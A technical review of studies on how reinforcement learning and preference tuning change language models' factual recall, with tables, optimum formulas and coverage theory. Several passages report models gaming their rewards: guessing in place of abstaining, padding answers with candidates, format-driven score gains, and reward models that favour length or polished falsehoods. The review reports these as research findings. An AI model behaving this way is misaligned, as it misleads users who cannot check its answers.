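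Neither reinforcement learning nor the other methods made a meaningful difference on SimpleQA, where the models answered few questions correctly to begin with. After reinforcement learning, Llama's accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, Qwen's fell from 4.2% to 3.9%, and OLMo's rose from 3.6% to 4.3%.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards, since a model that is almost always wrong has few successes to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other sets, where rewards were plentiful, improved on each other's test questions but not reliably on SimpleQA. Models of this size may not have stored most of the answers.

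### Practising on unknown facts

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated training facts from test facts more strictly. They searched Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, for passages that mention the subject and the answer of a PopQA question close together. Their training set had 731 questions for which they found no such passage, and their test set had 208 for which they found more than 100. They kept only questions that Qwen3 8B got wrong three times in a row.

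The training and test sets had no question types in common. The model trained on questions about the directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres of works, while the test questions were mostly about composers, parents and capitals.

After reinforcement learning on the apparently unseen facts, the model got 10.1% of the test questions right, up from 0%. SFT on the same training questions brought it to 0.96%. A larger model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, got 7.05% right after reinforcement learning and 0.64% after SFT. The test facts are common in pretraining text and neither method trained on them, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved the model's access to facts it already held.

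Dolma isn't Qwen's own training data, so Qwen may have seen some of the "unseen" facts in training. Many of the rewards probably went to facts that the model had stored but rarely produced, as with the hard questions in Yang and colleagues' study. If the facts were absent from its training data, the model could earn rewards only by lucky guesses, for example that an unknown film is a drama, and rewarding guesses about genres would be unlikely to help it remember composers.

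To find out which part of reinforcement learning matters, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B in six ways on the same questions:

| Method | Source of the answers | New samples | Learns from wrong answers? | Test questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | – | No | 0.96% (2) |
| Static rejection fine-tuning | The model | Never | No | 2.40% (5) |
| Iterated rejection fine-tuning | The model | Every batch | No | 9.62% (20) |
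| Offline GRPO | The model | Never | Yes | 3.37% (7) |
| Epoch-refresh GRPO | The model | Every pass | Yes | 7.69% (16) |
| Online GRPO | The model | Every update | Yes | 10.1% (21) |

Training on the model's own answers made little difference when they all came from the starting model. Most of the gain came when the model kept generating new answers as it improved. Learning from the wrong answers as well led to only one more correct answer out of 208 questions.

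### Do the wrong answers matter?

Zhang and colleagues find that fresh samples are nearly sufficient, but Yang and colleagues' version of rejection fine-tuning, which also drew new answers as the model improved, ended 7 to 12 points behind reinforcement learning on Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the combination of fresh samples and negative feedback, which makes wrong answers less likely.

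The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
| Main test | 3,300 questions from Natural Questions | 208 questions from PopQA |
| New samples in rejection fine-tuning | After each pass through the data | For each batch |
| Answers kept per question | One correct answer | All correct answers |
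| Response length | A single name or term | Up to 10,000 tokens |
| Lead of reinforcement learning | 7 to 12 points | 0.5 points |

The age of the samples is probably the most important difference. As in Pan and colleagues' analysis of DPO, pushing down all of the current model's samples equally has no net effect on average. Subtracting any constant b from the reward r therefore leaves the average update unchanged:

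$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the right-hand side is training on correct answers only. If b is the average reward, the left-hand side also directly lowers the probability of wrong answers. The two have the same average effect because raising the probability of right answers already lowers that of wrong ones. Explicit negative feedback only makes the individual updates less noisy.

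This equality holds only for fresh samples from the current model. In Zhang and colleagues' iterated version, the samples were at most one batch old. In Yang and colleagues' version, the model trained on a whole pass of answers from an earlier version of itself, so some of the benefit they credit to negative feedback may come from fresher samples.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to rare successes, and it skips questions that the model always gets right. Rejection fine-tuning keeps those questions and weights every retained answer equally. Since the model learned most from the hard questions, this difference in weighting could also explain part of the gap.

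The gap between reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning also depends on the test. On PopQA, the source of Zhang and colleagues' questions, Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning beat rejection fine-tuning by only 1 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues can't rule out a difference of that size, because their 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding negative feedback runs from −3.9 to +4.8 points. The upper end is almost half the total gain.

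Studies of reasoning are divided as well. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that training only on the model's own correct solutions works about as well as GRPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a large gap between the two methods on a counting task in which the model has to filter and transform a range of numbers. GRPO reached 77.8%, compared with 66.9% for rejection fine-tuning on samples from the starting model. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, each with new samples, reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. But GRPO drew new samples 300 times, so this result also doesn't show whether its advantage comes from negative feedback or fresher samples.

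*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones separately. According to Chaudhry's summary, rewards alone improved the model's first attempt but lowered pass@k at larger k, while penalties alone often matched GRPO. Penalties may therefore matter more for preserving a variety of answers than for the first answer, but nobody appears to have tested this on factual recall.

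A direct test would run GRPO on factual questions, drawing new samples before every update, then repeat the run with the advantages of all wrong answers set to zero and everything else unchanged. It would need more than one family of models and a much larger test set than Zhang and colleagues had. With the same spread of results, narrowing their margin of error to one point would take about 3,900 questions. If the two runs scored the same, the new samples would be the explanation, but if the full version stayed well ahead, Yang and colleagues would be right about negative feedback.

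### Reasoning towards a stored fact

The same kind of reward can train a model that reasons before it answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0.5 for a longer answer that contained it, with a small penalty for leaving out the required answer tags. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so the model could learn to write whatever text helped it recall the answer.

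The two measures were exact match and extracted recall. Exact match requires the answer to equal a reference answer. Extracted recall is more forgiving. A second model picks out the single answer that the response commits to, and that answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer. The extraction step stops a model from scoring by listing many guesses.

| Extracted recall | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
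|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1% | 30.7% | 25.5% | 3.5% |
| SFT on the starting model's successful reasoning | 63.8% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 34.9% | 27.6% | 4.1% |

SFT on successful reasoning is a form of rejection fine-tuning that never draws new samples. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it produced less than half of the gain on most of the tests. Ordinary SFT on the TriviaQA answers, with a line of filler in place of the reasoning, did much worse. It lowered TriviaQA recall to about 26%, far below the 45% that the untrained model reached with reasoning turned off.

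The SimpleQA score again rose only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues point out that Ma and Hewitt didn't separate better access to facts the model already held from exposure to new ones. Overlap between the training and test questions could affect the TriviaQA result in particular, so the smaller gains on the other sets are better evidence of improved recall.

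On TriviaQA, the trained model's reasoning was slightly longer than the untrained model's, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but not visibly better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. For a question about a dam, it listed Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the right answer. Ma and Hewitt note that the trained model sometimes seems to just guess more accurately after brief reasoning.

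Zhang and colleagues think the process is more orderly, with the model working through related facts to reach the one it needs. In their example, a reasoning model identified medical code 57.95 by recalling the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the correct entry, replacement of a urinary catheter. When they told models without reasoning training to recall a code's structure before answering, much of the gap between them and reasoning models disappeared. On a multiple-choice test of medical codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 24 points with a plain question and by 7.5 with the structured prompt.

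This supports the idea that the weaker model had stored many of the codes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the published models also differ in other parts of their training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The structured prompt also made the models evaluate each of the four options, which could help them eliminate wrong ones even without recalling the code.

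### Better recall, better guesses or better formatting?

Better formatting can raise a model's score without better recall. In Ma and Hewitt's TriviaQA results, exact match rose by 27.1 points but extracted recall by only 9.9, so almost two thirds of the gain in exact match came from stating the answer in the expected form.

Yang and colleagues avoided the worst of this by having a model judge the meaning of each answer. They also had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer the people rejected, so the models hadn't learned to fool it. But it rejected 11 right answers before training and only 5 afterwards. Accuracy in these samples rose from 45% to 59% by the judge's count and from 56% to 64% by the human count. The samples are small, but they suggest that some of the reported gain comes from answers becoming easier to grade. The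 same effect could explain some of the repairs on questions that had no answer marked right in 128 attempts.

Formatting is unlikely to explain most of the gain on Natural Questions. SFT directly teaches the format of the reference answers, and it added at most 3 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exact matches should also teach the format, but it added only 1 to 4 points, compared with 13 to 16 for the judge's reward. Yang and colleagues think the exact-match reward failed because it didn't reward correct answers that were worded differently, which left the model with too few successes. SFT isn't a perfect control, because it can also damage recall, which can hide a benefit from better formatting.

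Another possibility is that the model stops declining to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that a simple right-or-wrong reward treats "I don't know" like a wrong answer, and reports that abstention quickly fell to almost zero under such a reward. A guess can only help the score. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models in this way on Natural Questions, with a prompt that allowed them to abstain:

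| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama, SFT | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | 30.1% | 0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |

Extra guessing can't be the main cause of Llama's gain. Correct answers rose by almost 18 points although the model had abstained on only 6% of the questions, and wrong answers became rarer. Guessing may explain a good part of Qwen's gain, since SFT also ended all abstention and achieved half of the gain. The trained Qwen model was both right and wrong more often, which is worse for anyone who can't check the answers. Yang and colleagues asked for an answer every time and counted only right and wrong ones, so their results don't show how many of the newly correct answers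 replaced refusals.

A model can also learn what kinds of answer tend to be right. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by using different relations for training and testing, so practice on film genres can't teach the model which religions or sports are common answers. Their result is still open to other explanations:

- Their reward required only that a right answer appear somewhere in a response of up to 10,000 tokens. If they graded the test in the same way, a model could score by naming several candidates. Ma and Hewitt's extraction step was meant to prevent exactly this.
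- The gain amounts to 21 questions, and 25 of the 208 test questions ask for an occupation, a religion, a sport or a country, where a guess has a fair chance. A breakdown by relation would show whether the model had remembered composers or guessed religions.
- The 0% at the start is a result of how they chose the questions. A model that fails three times will sometimes succeed on the fourth attempt without any training. The low scores for SFT and static rejection fine-tuning suggest that this effect is small.
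- The trained model may simply write more before it answers. On PopQA as a whole, asking the untrained Qwen3 8B for an explanation with its answer raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 25.2%, a net gain equal to about 6% of the questions it had missed. This would still be better recall, but a prompt could achieve much of it.

A control with meaningless rewards would help to rule out such side effects. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes large gains for Qwen3 8B after training that rewarded incorrect answers, but none for Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2. The cause is disputed. One suggestion is that Qwen models had already memorised some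 of the test problems, and that almost any training of this kind brings the answers out.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a run with random rewards. This matters less for Yang and colleagues, because their gains on Natural Questions were largest in Llama and OLMo, the models that random rewards didn't help. Zhang and colleagues used only Qwen3 models in their controlled experiment. Chaudhry did include such controls on his counting task, also with a Qwen3 model. Accuracy fell from 67% to 48% with random rewards and to 64% with rewards for format alone, while rewards for correct answers raised it to 79%. But the format reward raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers from 43% to 60%, so researchers who measured only sampled answers in a factual study could mistake better formatting for better recall.

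## How does data coverage limit what later training can fix?

Reinforcement learning repaired many errors on questions that models could sometimes answer, but it barely helped on SimpleQA, where models rarely gave right answers to begin with. Preference pairs could teach a new fact if the chosen answer stated it. Both results depend on coverage, the extent to which the training data or the model's own samples contain the wanted answer.

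### Three places where an answer can be absent

| Kind of coverage | Where the answer has to appear | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Text coverage | Pretraining and SFT text | The model has nothing to recall, so the fact is missing |
| Pair coverage | The answers in the preference pairs | The DPO loss doesn't determine how probable the answer becomes |
| Sample coverage | The answers the model writes during training | Reinforcement learning never gets to reward the answer |

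An answer can have one kind of coverage without the others. Suppose a single county history in the pretraining data records that a bridge opened in 1931. The pretraining data covers the fact, but if the model answers 1931 only once in 10,000 tries, a normal training run may never sample it. An editor who knows the year can still write it into a preference pair. A model that has never read about the bridge can guess 1931, and a correctness reward will reinforce the guess.

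Preference pairs made from the SFT model's own answers contain only what the model could already sample, while pairs written by people or by a stronger model can include information it couldn't.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) measures coverage by the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality answers. It shows that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and that next-token training improves coverage as a side effect. The pretraining loss can be a poor guide to how well later training will work, because a model can predict most text well and still give almost no probability to the year a particular bridge opened.

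### The best result the objective allows

For training with a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for how far a reward can raise a rare answer. For a single prompt, the objective from the first section is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first section gave its solution, here called π*, without a proof:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

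Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same result.

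With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, let p be the reference model's probability of answering correctly. At the optimum it becomes

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

| Right answers before tuning | At the optimum, β = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 957 times |
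| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 6,878 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 21,552 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 22,026 times |
| None | 0% | – |

The objective also barely rewards learning the rarest answers. If the right answer starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the best model scores 0.31 on the objective, compared with 0.001 for the reference model. If it starts at 1 in a million, the best model scores only 0.002, so a model that never learned the answer would score almost as well.

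### Why real training misses the optimum

Real training can fall far short of these figures because it can reward only answers the model samples. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1 in a million and the model samples 128 answers to the question over the whole run. The chance that at least one is right is about 1 in 7,800.

Training can also exceed the figures, partly because developers often weaken or remove the KL penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left it out when they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero*, keeping the penalty in the first stage for stability and dropping it in the second to leave more room for exploration. With a weaker penalty, the optimum favours right answers even when they are very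 rare.

The other reason is that the formula adjusts each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding a correct answer to one question can therefore make the correct answer to another more likely before that second answer has been rewarded. This must have happened in the experiments where reinforcement learning corrected errors on questions outside the training set.

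Even the last row of the table is idealised, because these networks give every sequence of tokens some probability, although common sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. In practice, "none" means too rare to appear within the training budget.

The penalty doesn't always preserve the variety of the reference model's answers, even though the formula suggests it should. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty (β = 0.001), the model did about as well on the first attempt as it did without one, but its pass@128 was much lower.

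### What preference pairs leave undetermined

DPO aims for the same optimum, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Xiong and colleagues worked out what those pairs can determine. They assume an unlimited number of comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). For two answers that both appear in the data, the model with the lowest DPO loss then satisfies

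$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)}$$

The preference data determine the ratio between the probabilities of the answers they cover. Answers that appear in no preference pair don't enter the loss, so it doesn't constrain their probabilities.

Suppose the preference pairs only compare 1931 with 1913, and the loss is lowest when the model is 20 times as likely to answer 1931 as 1913. A model can reach that minimum by giving 1931 in 95% of its answers and 1913 in nearly all the rest, or by giving 1931 in 20%, 1913 in 1% and 1924 in the other 79%. Collecting more comparisons of the same two years can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

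Xiong and colleagues' remedy is to collect new comparisons as training goes on, much as the knowledge-editing method KDPO keeps updating its rejected answers.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared offline and online preference tuning mathematically. They made these assumptions:

- The pairs come from the reference model's own answers, and people's choices follow a hidden reward that has an upper and a lower limit.
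- Both methods learn this reward with a small average squared error ε, measured on the reference model's answers. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the model's own probabilities.
- In online tuning, a separate reward model gives scores no larger than R′ in size.

They then define two versions of coverage. Global coverage requires that, for every possible model π and every answer,

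$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}}$$

Local coverage requires a similar limit, $C_{\text{local}}$, but only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that the tuned models fall short of the optimum by at most

$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Online RLHF: } O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

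where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Online tuning needs only local coverage because the KL penalty applies to the answers that the model is currently writing. This keeps its KL divergence from the reference model below 2R′/β.

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Song and colleagues prove this using an example with three possible answers, which could be three years for the bridge. The reference model gives 1931 and 1913 but never 1924. Suppose DPO learns rewards for 1931 and 1913 that are each only 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, both years end up with about 90% of their ideal probability, and the remaining 10% goes to 1924. No pair contains 1924, so the loss doesn't penalize this mistake. The KL penalty, however, is infinite because the reference model never gives that year.

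This worst case shows that accurate learning on the covered answers doesn't prevent drift elsewhere, but not how often drift happens. For a real model, $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least one divided by the probability of the least likely answer, which is so large that the guarantee for DPO is useless in practice.

The better guarantee for online tuning is only that it comes close to π*, which assigns zero probability to any answer the reference model never gives. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply that online tuning can supply missing facts.

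Song and colleagues also built HyPO, a hybrid that combines ordinary DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples. In a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries in 50.5% of comparisons, up from 44.4% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B and general chat data, however, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 65.7% before tuning, 65.8% after DPO and 65.7% after HyPO. The training wasn't designed to teach facts, but the result fits the theory that better control of drift adds no knowledge.

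### What it costs to find a rare answer

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how many samples it takes to find a good answer that the base model rarely gives. They use the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimum raises any answer's probability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

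The "Increase" column in the table above gives this value for a single question. It is roughly the number of answers one has to draw before a good one appears by chance. That estimate is about right when the chance of a good answer is 1 in 1,000. It is too low when the chance is 1 in a million, because the optimum gives a good answer a probability of only 2% and an algorithm loses little by missing it.

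Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs roughly

$$T_{\text{samples}} \gtrsim \min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. The only way around this is to grade a large share of all possible answers. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden right answer to which the base model gives a low probability. The algorithm can either keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears, or search blindly through possible settings of the parameters, which can take even longer.

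The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many answers but can need far fewer of them graded, because at first it requests a reward only for answers that differ enough from those already graded. This saves money when experts do the grading, but the model still has to sample the right answer.

The proofs assume that training can change an answer's log-probability only through a fixed set of features, roughly as if only the network's last layer were trained. Real training changes every layer, so the theorem describes a simplified learner and isn't a strict limit on actual models.

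### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of sample coverage in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, so they could control exactly how often the training data showed a particular action.

In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out, and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works four times out of five. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so only the hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases. If locks change in 5% of games, the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

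The researchers varied how often this switch after two failures appeared in the data, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They then ran GRPO with a reward for getting out of the room. Each run had 102,400 attempts and no KL penalty.

When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of the 90 runs did, and training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The key still worked most of the time, so the model kept earning rewards for using it.

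Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine test puzzles (each with its own obstacle and tool), 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some but not all.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated it from the base model before training:

$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1 - (1 - q_i)^N\big)$$

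Here $q_i$ is the chance that one attempt at problem i makes the switch and wins, N is the number of attempts in a group, and r is the number of times the run repeats each problem. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

Counting groups worked better than counting attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256. When the runs with groups of 256 went through the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, all 10 succeeded.

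Allowing more attempts also helped. At a rate of 1 in 232, every run had failed with the original number of attempts. When the researchers allowed four or eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, almost exactly as many as the formula predicted. They estimate that a 50% chance of learning a switch ten times rarer would require about 40 times the original number of attempts.

The formula shows how quickly the cost grows. With groups of 16 and the same success rate p on every problem, the figures are:

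| Success rate p | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Groups needed for 35 expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | About 2,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | About 2.2 million |

The threshold of 35 doesn't transfer to single facts. The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, and they were learning a general skill in a puzzle world. Every winning switch, on any obstacle, reinforced the same behavior of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

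A correct answer about one bridge's opening year does little to help the model learn another's. If a question about a bridge appears eight times in a training run, with 16 answers each time and p = 0.001, the expected number of successful groups is only 0.13. The number of successful groups needed to teach a single fact is unknown, but it may be far fewer than 35, since the model has only one answer to learn.

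The threshold also changed with the training settings, even in the puzzle world. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about 50%.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning does not extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved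 within 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also found that training on a stronger model's written solutions did raise pass@k above the base model's at every k tested. This fits the distinction between kinds of coverage, because those solutions add new text to the training data.

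On the other side of the dispute, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Tang and colleagues found support for both views. In their trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on the first attempt kept climbing. They conclude that during reinforcement learning a model first discovers solutions and then produces them more reliably.

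Part of the early rise could come from the base model learning to write out complete solutions in the required format. Even if a solution appears within 1,024 attempts only after training, the model may already have been able to produce it. If training raises the solution's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per attempt, the chance of seeing it within 1,024 attempts goes from 10% to 87%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can't invent mathematical concepts that are absent from the pretraining data.

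The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a base model's abilities comes from combining known skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing ones they already have. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model learned simple symbol-rewriting rules in pretraining and was then rewarded only for correct final answers. Afterwards it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained model could handle more numbers than it had seen in training, as well as expressions with new structures.

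Training doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems in SFT learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that had seen no multi-part examples in SFT made no progress, even though it knew how to do each part. The paper notes that this failure conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that training on separate maths skills usually didn't enable models to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

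*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supplies a few of the missing examples. It samples many answers to find problems that a model almost never solves, trains the model on a small number of a teacher's solutions to them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the model apply the new method reliably. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved.

### Why an arbitrary fact is different from a skill

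A model can work out some answers by combining skills it already has. If it can multiply single digits and add, it can work out 47 × 86, and practice on other multiplications helps because the procedure is the same. But it can't work out whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1913 from the bridge's name, its location or anything else it knows.

Song and colleagues tested a simple version of this difference, using lists of answers in place of a language model. In one experiment, 100 answers shared 16 underlying features that determined their rewards. The preference pairs covered only 50 of the answers and left out the best one. DPO and online tuning still raised the best answer's probability, because both methods could learn from the pairs which features were valuable. In the other experiment, 500 answers had unrelated rewards, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO then moved probability to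 the uncovered answers, but it could favour poor ones over the best.

A model can sometimes guess a fact it hasn't learned if there are few plausible answers. If it guesses evenly among 100 possible years, it will take 100 attempts on average to produce the right one, which a reward can then reinforce. Guessing an architect's name from a million equally likely names would take a million attempts on average.

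Developers also have little reason to teach facts this way. To reward the answer 1931, the grader normally needs to have the year already, and a developer who has it can put it straight into the training text. Code is different because a programmer can check it by running it, without having a correct solution.

A model can answer some factual questions by combining facts it has stored. For example, a model that has stored the opening years of two bridges can learn to say which is older, and practice on other pairs of bridges should help. Recall may also be a general skill that improves with practice, which would explain how reinforcement learning on one set of questions can improve answers to others, provided the model has already stored the facts.

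## When does preference tuning itself cause factual errors?

Preference tuning pushes a model towards whatever earns a higher score, which is not always the truth. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows how this can undo a right answer. Suppose the SFT model answers the bridge question with 1931 in a share p of its attempts and with 1913 in the rest. Suppose also that the reward for the wrong answer is higher by Δ, because the reward model favours the more polished sentence around it. At the optimum, the odds of the right answer are

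$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

With p = 80%, β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the tuned model gives the right year only 35% of the time, even though it had already stored the year. The wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one once Δ exceeds β log(p/(1 − p)). This threshold is 0.14 here but would be only 0.02 if the model had started at 55%, so even a slight bias in the reward can make a model start getting facts wrong that it only just got right before tuning.

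### Rewards for length and detail

Reward models tend to favour longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. It then tested which version four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges preferred. The paper reported that the wordier version won 60% of comparisons and the version laid out as a list won 90%. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning with a reward for length alone did about as well as with a learned reward model.

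Longer answers contain a larger share of errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of correct statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of statements is proportional to length, the longest biographies contain almost nine times as many errors as the shortest.

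Early mistakes did not seem to cause later ones. When Zhao and colleagues put a false detail into the first sentence of a biography, the rest was about as accurate as before. The length of the preceding text did not affect accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, so the researchers conclude that the model runs out of high-confidence facts and starts generating less certain ones.

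A reward for length makes a model keep writing after its reliable knowledge has run out. The errors are in the added claims, while the facts at the start of the answer can stay correct. A model that used to answer a question about a bridge with "1931" might now add the engineer's name and get it wrong.

### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Rewarding confidence can make a model get a question wrong that it used to get right. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. One answer is just "Canberra", and the other is a fuller sentence that names Sydney and calls it the country's most iconic city. If an annotator prefers the Sydney answer, DPO raises its probability and lowers that of "Canberra", even in a model that nearly always answered correctly before.

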